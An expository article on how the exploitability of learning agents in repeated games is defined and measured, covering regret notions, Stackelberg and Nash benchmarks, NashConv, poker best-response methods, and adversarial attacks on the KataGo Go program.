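# How the exploitability of a learning agent is defined and measured

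## Repeated games, learners and the benchmarks of play

In game theory, a learning agent is a player that chooses each move by applying a fixed rule to the record of play so far. Hartline notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) that sellers on online marketplaces and advertisers on Google already delegate decisions to algorithms of this general kind. Many of the standard rules are proven to earn, over a long enough run, nearly as much per round as the best single action would have earned. But that comparison holds the opponent's moves fixed. An opponent who knows the rule can choose moves to influence the agent's later responses, and may gain substantially by doing so.

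A learning agent's exploitability is therefore how much such an opponent can gain, or how much the agent can lose, relative to some benchmark. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the benchmark. The usual candidates come from elementary game theory, and one small game is enough to show that they differ.

### A game in a table

Two players each pick an action without seeing the other's choice, and a table lists their payoffs for each pair of actions. In the table below, the row player is the optimizer and the column player is the learner. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first.

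| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The game appears in Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, as an illustration of what commitment is worth.

A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. If the optimizer plays Up with probability p, the learner's expected payoff is p from Left and 1 − p from Right. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy, so the learner's best response is Left when p is above one half, Right when p is below one half, and either action when p equals one half.

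In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. This game has only one. Up gives the optimizer 1 more than Down in either column, so the optimizer plays Up, the learner answers with Left, and both get 1. The optimizer would do better in the cell (2, 1), and the learner would do no worse, but the optimizer can't bring about that outcome just by promising to play Down. Once the learner had chosen Right, the optimizer would gain another unit by playing Up instead.

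Up strictly dominates Down because it beats Down whatever the opponent does. A mixture of actions can also strictly dominate an action. For example, if the learner had a third action, Middle, worth 0.4 against both Up and Down, neither Left nor Right would beat it in both rows. A coin flip between Left and Right would earn 0.5 in each row, so it would strictly dominate Middle. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, give an equivalent definition in terms of best responses. An action is strictly dominated if no strategy of the opponent makes it a best response. It is weakly dominated if some strategy makes it a best response but none makes it the *only* one. If Middle's payoff were 0.5, it would be weakly dominated, since it would tie with Left and Right at p = 1/2 and do worse than one of them at every other p.

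A slight change in the payoffs almost always removes weak dominance. Theorems about learners often assume that it does not occur, as *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) does. In the original two-column game, the learner has no weakly or strictly dominated action.

### What a player can guarantee itself

A cautious player might ignore the opponent's motives and choose the mixed strategy with the highest expected payoff against the opponent's most damaging reply. That payoff is the player's security value.

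If the learner plays Left with probability q, it gets q against Up and 1 − q against Down. The smaller of these is largest at q = 1/2, so the learner's security value is 0.5. The optimizer can guarantee itself 1 by playing Up, and it can't guarantee more because no row gives it more than 1 when the learner plays Left.

In a zero-sum game the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, and the cautious assumption becomes a realistic one: an opponent who pursues its own payoff is by that very fact doing as much damage as it can. Write A for the table of the optimizer's payoffs, x for its mixed strategy and y for the learner's. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

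max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

The left side is the highest payoff the optimizer can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the learner can hold the optimizer. The two are equal, and this number is called the value of the game.

*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) introduces the subject with a penalty kick. The kicker picks a side and the goalkeeper dives to one. If each player scores 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, the value of the game is 0, which either player can secure by choosing sides with a fair coin. The goalkeeper loses whatever the kicker earns above 0.

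Zero-sum games are unusually easy to judge because, as Conitzer explains, the optimizer gets the same amount in a Nash equilibrium, by playing cautiously, and by announcing its best mixed strategy in advance. In general-sum games, where the payoffs need not add up to a constant, these benchmarks can differ. In the Up/Down game, the optimizer's Nash payoff and security value are both 1, but it gets considerably more by announcing its strategy in advance.

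### What commitment is worth

Suppose the optimizer can commit to a strategy before the learner moves, and the learner can see the commitment. The textbook example is a firm that fixes its output before its rival does. If the optimizer commits to Down, the learner plays Right and the payoffs are (2, 1), which already gives the optimizer twice its Nash equilibrium payoff.

The optimizer can earn still more by committing to a mixture. As long as p, the probability of Up, is at most one half, Right remains a best response, and the optimizer earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Committing to Up with probability 0.49 yields 2.49. Once p exceeds one half, the learner switches to Left and the optimizer's payoff drops to p. The best commitment is half Up and half Down, which gives the optimizer 2.5 and the learner 0.5.

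That 2.5 is the optimizer's Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can get per round by committing to a mixed strategy when the other player best-responds and breaks ties in the committer's favour. It is never below the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, because the player could commit to its equilibrium strategy and the other's equilibrium strategy would still be a best response.

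The clause about ties matters because the learner is indifferent at exactly half and half, and if it chose Left, the optimizer would get 0.5 instead of 2.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost all games the best commitment is either a pure action or a mixture that relies on a tie of this sort, where another best response by the follower would leave the leader worse off. Even if every tie goes against the leader, in almost all games it can get within any small ε of the best commitment's value by shifting the mixture slightly. Here, using 0.49 instead of 0.50 lowers the optimizer's payoff by only 0.01.

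| Up/Down game, payoff per round | Optimizer | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium: Up, Left | 1 | 1 |
| Security value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimizer commits to Down, learner answers Right | 2 | 1 |
| Optimizer commits to half Up and half Down, learner answers Right | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The best commitment plays a strictly dominated action half the time. This can be optimal because committing is meant to change the other player's action, whereas dominance compares actions with the other player's action held fixed.

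### The game repeated, and a learner in it

Now let the two play the same game for T rounds and add up their payoffs. In round t the optimizer plays a mixed strategy x_t and the learner plays y_t. A learning algorithm is a function that takes the history of play and returns the learner's next mixed strategy. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues write it as

y_t = A_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

with one such function for each round. After each round the learner finds out what every one of its actions would have earned against x_t. This is the full-feedback model. In the harder "bandit" model the learner sees only the payoff of the action it actually took.

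*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) assumes an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs and the learner's update rule, and that plans over the whole horizon. Given any sequence of its own moves, the optimizer can in principle work out how the learner would respond at every step. It therefore looks for the best sequence of moves, and will accept a loss now if the learner's later responses more than make up for it. Few real opponents know this much, but the assumption is still useful for safety guarantees because any upper bound on what this optimizer can earn also applies to an opponent who knows less.

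What can the learner promise itself in return? The standard answer is low regret, an idea that goes back to James Hannan in 1957. Write u_L for the learner's payoff. Its regret, or external regret where other kinds are in play, is

Regret(T) = max over b of Σ_t u_L(x_t, b) − Σ_t u_L(x_t, y_t).

The first term is what the best single action b would have earned against the moves the optimizer actually made, and the second is what the learner earned. An algorithm is no-regret if, whatever the optimizer does, its regret is at most some bound that grows more slowly than T, written o(T). Total regret can still grow under this definition. For example, a regret of √T is 1,000 units after a million rounds, or a thousandth of a unit per round.

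No rule that picks a predictable pure action each round can be no-regret in general. Hartline gives the general argument, and the Up/Down game shows how it works. Whenever the optimizer foresees Left it plays Down, and whenever it foresees Right it plays Up. The learner earns 0 in every round. Yet one of its two columns would have earned at least T/2, because Left pays 1 in every round of Up and Right pays 1 in every round of Down. The learner has to randomize. (The function A_t can still be deterministic, since what it returns is a distribution.)

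The best-known rule that does this is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge or exponential weights. Let S_t(b) be the total that action b would have earned before round t. The learner then plays b with probability

y_t(b) = exp(η S_t(b)) / Σ_{b′} exp(η S_t(b′)).

Actions with a better record get more weight, and the learning rate η > 0 sets how strongly the record affects the weights. Suppose η = 0.1 and the optimizer plays Up for the first twenty rounds. Left has then accumulated a payoff of 20 and Right 0, so the learner plays Left with probability 0.88. If the optimizer then plays Down ten times, Left earns nothing in those rounds, but the learner still plays Left with probability 0.73 afterward. The optimizer knows exactly how slowly the learner adjusts.

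A small η makes the learner slow to find good actions, while a large η makes it overreact to each swing in the opponent's play. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the usual regret bound as A/η + BηT, where A and B are constants. The two terms balance when η is proportional to 1/√T, and total regret is then at most of order √T. With a well-chosen η, Hartline's bound on expected regret per round is 2√(ln k / T) for k actions with payoffs between 0 and 1. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.017 per round, or 167 in total.

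### Exploited, compared with what?

In the Up/Down game, an optimizer facing a multiplicative-weights learner can play Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51 in every round. The learner's expected payoff per round is then 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so it plays Right more and more often. As the number of rounds grows, the optimizer's average payoff approaches 2.49 and the learner's approaches 0.51.

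Whether the learner has been exploited depends on the benchmark. Its regret per round is close to zero, since playing Left against the same moves would have earned slightly less. Its payoff is also slightly above its security value of 0.5. But that payoff is only about half of what it would get at the Nash equilibrium, while the optimizer earns roughly two and a half times its own Nash payoff.

A stubborn player who instead chooses Left in every round does very badly by the standard of regret, since Right would have given it a total payoff T higher if the optimizer had played Down throughout. But an optimizer maximizing its own payoff will play Up against Left, so the stubborn player will get 1 per round, nearly twice what the no-regret learner gets. External regret misses this because it is calculated from the moves the optimizer made against the learner, and the optimizer would have moved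 differently against the stubborn player. Policy regret accounts for how the opponent would react to the alternative. Swap regret keeps the opponent's moves fixed but allows a separate replacement for each of the learner's actions.

The optimizer's payoff is also an unreliable measure of harm to the learner. If the optimizer plays Down in every round and the learner settles on Right, the optimizer earns twice its Nash payoff and the learner is no worse off than at the equilibrium. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite earlier work on auctions in which a seller takes a learning buyer's entire surplus, and on contracts in which both sides profit because the learner can be steered. The problem hardly arises in a zero-sum game. In Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's penalty-kick example, a no-regret goalkeeper holds the kicker's total payoff over T rounds to at most T times the value of the game, plus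 o(T), and whatever she earns above the value is his loss. In a general-sum game, the no-regret guarantee does not similarly limit the optimizer's payoff, and a high payoff for the optimizer need not mean a low one for the learner. A definition of exploitation therefore has to specify whose payoff is measured and what it is compared with.

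## Exploitability of a fixed strategy and how it is estimated

In a two-player zero-sum game the natural benchmark is the value of the game. The exploitability of a strategy is a best-responding opponent's payoff minus that value. In the notation of the minimax theorem, with y as the player's mixed strategy and v as the value,

exploitability(y) = (max over x of xᵀAy) − v.

In *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) express the same quantity as the player's equilibrium payoff minus the player's payoff against a best response.

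If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average. Always playing rock would earn it 0, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

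For a player who never changes strategy, this number determines the most an opponent can expect to win. Over 1,000 rounds, an opponent can expect to win at most 250 units, however far ahead it plans, because its moves don't affect what the player does next.

By the minimax theorem, v is the smallest value that max over x of xᵀAy can take as y varies. Exploitability is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when y is a minimax strategy, meaning one that attains this minimum. In rock-paper-scissors, the only minimax strategy is to play each action with probability 1/3.

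An unexploitable strategy may still earn very little. The uniform mixture earns 0 on average against every opponent, even one who always plays rock. A player who faces the half-rock opponent and plays paper with probability α, otherwise picking uniformly, earns 0.25α per round. But its own exploitability is now α, because an opponent who switched to scissors would beat the extra paper every time. The possible loss is therefore four times the expected profit. Liu and colleagues' method for poker has a similar parameter, and they prove an upper bound on exploitability that rises with it. They also describe a rule by Ganzfried and Sandholm for repeated games, under which a player risks only as much as it has already won, in expectation, above the equilibrium payoff. Such a player never does worse overall than it would by playing the equilibrium strategy throughout.

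### NashConv, and games where the number means less

A related measure, NashConv, applies to a whole set of strategies, one for each player. It adds up what each player could gain by deviating while the others stay put:

NashConv(π) = Σ_i [ u_i(best response to π_−i, π_−i) − u_i(π) ],

where π_−i stands for the strategies of everyone except player i. It is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium.

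Suppose the half-rock player meets an opponent who always plays paper. The half-rock player loses 0.25 per round and could win 1 by switching to scissors, a gain of 1.25. The paper player is already best-responding, so its gain is 0 and NashConv is 1.25. A player's gain is a poor measure of how exploitable its own strategy is. The paper player has nothing to gain, but its exploitability is 1, while the half-rock player's is 0.25. These also add up to 1.25, and the sum equals NashConv for any pair of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "exploitability" for NashConv divided by the number of players, which in such a game is the average of the two strategies' exploitabilities.

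The definition for a single strategy fails in a general-sum game for two reasons. First, there is no single value to subtract, because the usual benchmarks can differ, as they do in the Up/Down game. Second, a best response need not be the most damaging reply. In the Up/Down game, an opponent could hold a learner that always plays Left to a payoff of 0 by playing Down, but it would give up one unit of its own payoff.

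NashConv is still zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, but it measures the players' strategies as a combination, not individually. For example, two drivers who must choose a side of the road have one equilibrium in which both keep left and another in which both keep right. If each driver follows a different equilibrium, they crash, even though both are playing equilibrium strategies.

With three or more players, the guarantee fails even in zero-sum games. For example, suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who is alone in its choice pays 1 to each of the others. It is a Nash equilibrium for all three to flip fair coins, since no player can gain by deviating alone. But if two of them always choose heads, the player still flipping a coin is alone half the time and loses 1 per round on average. The equilibrium strategy protects a player here against one deviating opponent,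 but not against two at once.

### Computing a best response

Once the agent's strategy is fixed, its opponent faces a one-player decision problem, because the agent's moves become chance events with known probabilities. A program can find the opponent's best response by working backwards from the end of the game. It finds the best action at each of the last decisions, then uses those results to choose at the decisions before them. In poker, the opponent can't see the agent's cards, so it has to choose one action for all the hands the agent might hold. The program weights each hand by how likely the agent would have been to make its earlier moves with that hand.

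Computing exploitability exactly requires, in the worst case, visiting every position in the game. Johanson and others did this in 2011 for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which fixes the size of each bet and has about 10¹⁴ decision points. Timbers and colleagues give figures of around 10¹⁶⁰ for the no-limit version and around 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, which are far too large for exact computation.

One can still build a good opponent, though perhaps not the best one, and measure how much it wins. Apart from sampling error, its average payoff above the game value is a lower bound on exploitability, since a true best response would earn at least as much. The bound holds regardless of how the opponent's strategy was found. For example, an opponent trained against a rough imitation of the agent may play worse, but its winnings against the real agent still give a lower bound.

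The opponent's winnings are only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. High winnings prove that the agent is exploitable, but low winnings don't prove that it is sound, because the opponent may have missed a weakness.

### Local best response

The first widely used method of this kind for no-limit poker was local best response (LBR), which Lisý and Bowling published in 2016. It needs the agent's full strategy but very little computing power. Timbers and colleagues describe how it works, as does *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker research.

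LBR keeps a probability for each hand the agent might hold and updates these probabilities after every action. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally likely at first, and the agent bets with all its strong hands and a third of its weak ones. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is 3/4. LBR then estimates the value of each available action by assuming that both players will only check or call from there to the end. If calling costs 5 chips, the pot holds 20, and LBR's hand beats only the weak ones, a call is worth 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 5 = 1.25 chips, while folding is worth 0. LBR takes the action with the highest value and repeats the procedure at its next turn.

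The results depend heavily on which bet sizes LBR may use and when. Against Slumbot, a strong no-limit program of 2016, Lisý and Bowling's LBR won 522 or 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on the bet sizes. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) When they made LBR check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 4,020 and 3,763. Removing options can't help a true best response, but it presumably helped LBR because LBR's assumption about later betting is least accurate early in a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on average, half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so Slumbot is more than five times as exploitable as that player.

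Timbers and colleagues also cite a case in which LBR's result against one fixed strategy ranged from −867 to 46, depending on which bets were allowed. A negative result is useless as a lower bound because exploitability is never below zero.

### ISMCTS-BR

Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that did not rely on poker-specific assumptions. Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, replaces LBR's one-step look with a tree search and its check-or-call assumption with a neural network that learns from experience. At each of its turns the exploiter, as one may call an opponent that someone trains for this purpose, does the following:

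1. It samples a complete state of the game, hidden cards included, from the exact probabilities that the agent's strategy and the play so far imply.
2. It simulates play from that state. At the agent's turns it draws a move from the agent's own strategy. At its own turns it favours moves that have done well in earlier simulations or that its network rates highly, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.
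3. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates the position's value, and the algorithm credits that estimate to the moves that led there.
4. After a set number of simulations, it chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

Training on these results then shifts the network's value estimates toward the actual outcomes of games and its move preferences toward the moves selected by the search.

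Timbers and colleagues tested how close this comes to a true best response by trying it on strategies whose exploitability they could compute exactly. The table gives results for three crude strategies in limit hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind, summed over the two seats.

| Agent's strategy | Exact NashConv | ISMCTS-BR | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
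| Uniformly random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

LBR does very well against the agent that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is true for that agent. Against random play, LBR finds less than two thirds of the exploitability, while ISMCTS-BR finds about 90%. In seven small games, ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exploitability of rough approximations of an equilibrium, which are harder to exploit than any of these agents.

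ISMCTS-BR did less well against Slumbot. It won 1,259 per hand from a reconstruction of the program, which was more than unrestricted LBR had won from the original but less than a third of LBR's best result. The reconstruction may not have been identical to the original. Even so, the comparison shows that a lower bound can be far below the true exploitability in a large game, where there is no exact figure to check it against.

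Timbers and colleagues trained two Go programs with the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, but they trained the value estimates differently in each. The first program won only 23% of its games against the second, but the exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, won about 20% of its games against the first and about 40% against the second. The researchers concluded that the first program was less exploitable, even though it lost head to head. They then trained the exploiter against opponents that searched very little at first and gradually increased their search to full strength. The exploiter's win rate rose to around 90%.

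Converting win rates to exploitability makes the first result look even weaker. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the exploiter plays both colours equally often, a win rate of w gives it an average of 2w − 1 per game. A 90% win rate therefore puts exploitability at 0.8 or more, out of a maximum of 1. But win rates of 40% and 20% give lower bounds of −0.2 and −0.6, which strictly establish nothing about exploitability. The gap between the two programs may have reflected how much progress the exploiter had made against each one rather than how exploitable they were.

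Timbers and colleagues point out that the course of the exploiter's training is also informative. In a small poker game, an equilibrium approximation and a strategy that folded every hand had almost the same exact exploitability, 1.01 and 1 respectively, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the equilibrium approximation. Exploitability measures only how large a strategy's weakness is, and for some purposes it matters as much how hard that weakness is to find.

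### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best-known exploiters play against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, so the exploitability of that version is at least 0.94. KataGo needs to search only a few dozen positions per move to play at a superhuman level. A later adversary could beat KataGo even when it searched ten million positions per move.

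The attack gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe, and the adversary captures it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. The adversary is otherwise a poor player that amateurs can beat, which is why ordinary play against strong opponents had never exposed the weakness.

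KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two of their own by training new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
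|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries but often lost to new ones. For the last row, Tseng and colleagues tested a suspicion that the weakness came from convolutional networks, which read a board by combining small local patches. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which doesn't have that structure, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

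Most successful adversaries used variations on the ring that a human would hardly notice. The 91% result in the first row is an exception. In those games, KataGo gives away two stones in a sequence that relies on taking one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture.

Each defence did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 positions per move, but its training run reached no more than 4% at 4,096. The 42% in the table is also too low to give a positive lower bound on exploitability, though it's a poor result for a program of this strength against an adversary with one effective tactic.

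Tseng and colleagues therefore also ask how much computing power a successful attack takes. The adversary in the first row needed 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the one that won 81% needed less than 5%. Patching a known attack took even less, since the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power as the defending side over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe, but as of their tests in 2024 nobody had shown that it would.

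Their experiment also shows that a bound can mislead. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did rather badly, so that round's program looked robust. The final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all three of those programs. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

### Exploiters in Liar's Poker

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) used trained exploiters to track the progress of Solly, an agent that plays a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands. When everyone else challenges a bid and the bidder lets it stand, the players count that digit. The bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the bid was correct and loses 1 unit to each if it was wrong.

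Solly learned by playing against itself, and Dewey and colleagues saved frozen copies, or checkpoints, along the way. For the three-player game, they used standard reinforcement learning to train exploiters against each checkpoint, one for each seat, with copies of that checkpoint in the other two seats. Out of a maximum of 2 units per round, the exploiters earned about 1.0 against a checkpoint from early in training and about 0.25 against later ones.

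Dewey and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds. The decline could in principle mean that Solly's weaknesses became harder to find but stayed just as large. An exploiter network with layers four times as wide did no better, which suggests that the exploiters were not too small. A different training method might still have found more.

The figures also differ from exploitability in the two-player sense because they estimate NashConv per player. With three copies of Solly at the table, the average payoff is 0, so 0.25 is what one player could gain by deviating alone. That figure does not limit what Solly could lose to two opponents whose play happens to fit together. Dewey and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they seated Solly with two copies of OpenAI's o3 model. Both copies bid honestly, so one could read the other's hand from its bids. That copy won 15 units per 100 rounds,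 while the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3.

The two-player version of the game does allow a proper lower bound. An exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of 3, so Solly's exploitability is probably above 0.1 units per hand. Expert human players won 4 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 10, which is indistinguishable from an even match, so their results alone would not have revealed Solly's weakness.

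### What a frozen checkpoint leaves out

In all these experiments, the agent stayed fixed while the exploiter learned. This setup fits Solly and KataGo, which don't learn from one game to the next when they play. Tseng and colleagues mention, as future work, defences that update the program while an adversary is probing it.

For an agent that learns during play, a checkpoint captures only the strategy it is using at one moment. Suppose a multiplicative-weights learner with η = 0.1 has arrived at the half-rock mixture. A frozen copy would lose 0.25 per round to paper indefinitely. If the opponent keeps playing paper, the learner itself loses 0.25 in the first round, 0.18 in the second, 0.11 in the third and 0.03 in the fourth, as it shifts from rock toward scissors. From the fifth round on, the opponent loses. The opponent can change its own moves, but then it has to plan around the effect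 of each move on the learner, which is harder to compute than a best response to a frozen strategy. Even an exact value for the checkpoint's exploitability would not measure how much such an opponent could win.

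## Exploitability relative to a reference agent

A learner's long-run frequencies of play are as poor a guide to its exploitability as a checkpoint is. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. Suppose the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so the value of the game is 0. The learner uses fictitious play, choosing whichever side would have earned more against the optimizer's past moves, and heads if there is a tie.

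An optimizer who knows the rule expects heads in the first round and plays tails. Tails would have earned the learner more, so the learner plays tails in the second round, and the optimizer plays heads. Heads and tails are then tied again, and the cycle repeats.

After any even number of rounds, the learner has played heads exactly half the time. A player who flipped a fair coin would have the same frequencies in the long run and an exploitability of 0, but this learner loses every round. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) uses the same game to show that announcing a pure action earns −1, while uniform mixing earns 0. Fictitious play amounts to announcing a pure action in every round, because the optimizer can compute the learner's next action.

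### Two definitions for a learner

A measure for learners therefore has to cover the whole course of play. Let A be the learner's algorithm, and let σ be the opponent's strategy, which gives the opponent's next move after every possible history. Let U_O(σ, A) and U_L(σ, A) be the expected total payoffs of the opponent and the learner over T rounds.

One definition looks at what the optimizer can earn:

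surplus(A) = max over σ of U_O(σ, A) − bT,

where b is a benchmark payoff per round. If the game is zero-sum, b is its value, and the learner plays the same mixed strategy in every round, then the surplus is T times the exploitability of that strategy.

The other definition looks at what the learner misses:

shortfall(A) = max over σ and R of [U_L(σ, R) − U_L(σ, A)],

where R is a reference agent that takes the learner's seat. The reference agents might be players who always take the same action, or they might be other learning algorithms. Someone who uses this definition has to say which reference agents count, and also which opponents.

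For fictitious play in matching pennies, both definitions give T if the benchmark is the value of the game and the reference agent flips a fair coin. In a general-sum game they can disagree because they measure different players' payoffs. The shortfall also includes losses caused by opponents who lower their own payoffs. In the Up/Down game, for example, the stubborn player who always chooses Left has a shortfall of T relative to an agent that always plays Right, but only an opponent who gives up its own payoff by playing Down would cause this shortfall.

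### Choosing the benchmark

Suppose the optimizer averages 2.5 per round in the Up/Down game and the learner averages 0.5.

| Benchmark (optimizer's payoff, learner's payoff) | Optimizer's gain per round | Learner's loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Security values (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Optimizer's best commitment (2.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

The same play counts as heavy exploitation by the first row and as none at all by the last.

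The security value is a very easy benchmark for the learner to meet. Against any sequence of moves, the best single action earns at least the security value on average, so every no-regret learner gets at least that much in the long run. The Nash payoff is a more demanding benchmark, but many games have several equilibria with different payoffs, and someone then has to choose which one to use.

The argument for using the Stackelberg value as the baseline is that the optimizer can easily earn it. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) points out that any no-regret learner eventually best-responds to an opponent who keeps playing the same mixed strategy, so an optimizer who knows the game can earn about its Stackelberg value against any such learner. To earn more, it must change its strategy over time to take advantage of how the learner adjusts.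 A surplus above the Stackelberg value therefore isolates the weakness that comes from the learning rule. The learner's owner can't tell from this surplus, or from a surplus above the Nash payoff, whether some other agent would have earned more, because exploitation sometimes benefits both sides.

The benchmark can also be what the opponent would earn by running a particular learning algorithm. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché study a "learning game" in which each player's owner submits a learning algorithm and receives its long-run average payoff. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither owner could earn more than they already do by submitting a different one.

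Clifton and Riché built a learner, L-TFT, with such an equilibrium in mind. It learns to maximize the two players' joint payoff, and it punishes the other player whenever a statistical test suggests they aren't doing the same. They tested it against an exploiter that simulates this test and acts selfishly only when it predicts the test won't detect the selfishness. L-TFT still reached the cooperative payoffs in an iterated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, but the exploiter doesn't plan ahead, so a better one might have found a surplus.

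### Replaying the game with another agent

To compute a shortfall, we must decide how the opponent would have treated the reference agent. The simplest choice is to play the reference agent against the opponent's recorded moves. If each reference agent repeats a single action, this gives external regret. The alternative is to play the reference agent against the opponent's strategy, which may react to it differently than it did to the learner. This gives policy regret, which *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defined for opponents who adapt.

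Let a_t be the learner's move in round t and o_t the opponent's. Let o_t(a) be the move the opponent would have made in round t if the learner had played a from the start. Then

policy regret = max over a of Σ_t u_L(o_t(a), a) − Σ_t u_L(o_t, a_t).

External regret uses the recorded move o_t in place of o_t(a), so the two are equal if the opponent ignores the learner's moves. Otherwise, external regret describes a strange situation in which, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari put it, the opponent reacts to the learner's original moves while the learner secretly plays different ones.

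They also show that a learner could lower its external regret by playing badly. Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain action, the opponent makes every action equally terrible in the next round. A learner that repeats this action forever learns nothing useful, yet it has almost no external regret, because no other action would have done better against the opponent's recorded moves.

### The prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

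In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or T + 4 in total. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects. Against those same moves, always cooperating would have earned 3, so the learner's external regret is 0. But tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating with a learner that always cooperated, and that learner would have earned 3T. The defecting learner's policy regret is therefore 3T − (T + 4) = 2T − 4.

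A learner that always cooperates earns 3T. The opponent also cooperates in every round, and defecting against those recorded moves would have earned 5T, so the learner's external regret is 2T.

| Learner, over 100 rounds | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

By external regret, the learner with barely a third of the other's payoff is the one that played perfectly.

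More flexible learners face the same conflict. In every round, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so a learner's external regret is at least the number of rounds in which it cooperates. A no-regret learner can cooperate in only o(T) rounds, so it earns about 1 per round against tit-for-tat and has a policy regret of about 2T.

A learner with low policy regret, by contrast, has to cooperate in all but o(T) rounds, because defecting d times in a row and then returning to cooperation earns it 2d − 1 less than cooperating throughout. This leaves it with an external regret of about 2T, so no learner can keep both kinds of regret low against tit-for-tat.

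*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) compares the outcomes when both players follow one standard or the other. In its version of the game, two players who minimize external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate and get 0.6 each, but their external regret grows in proportion to T.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

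*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of the conflict. For any fixed memory length of at least three moves, including the current one, the paper constructs payoffs under which every sequence of play with sublinear policy regret has linear external regret, and vice versa. Sublinear means o(T), and linear means at least proportional to T.

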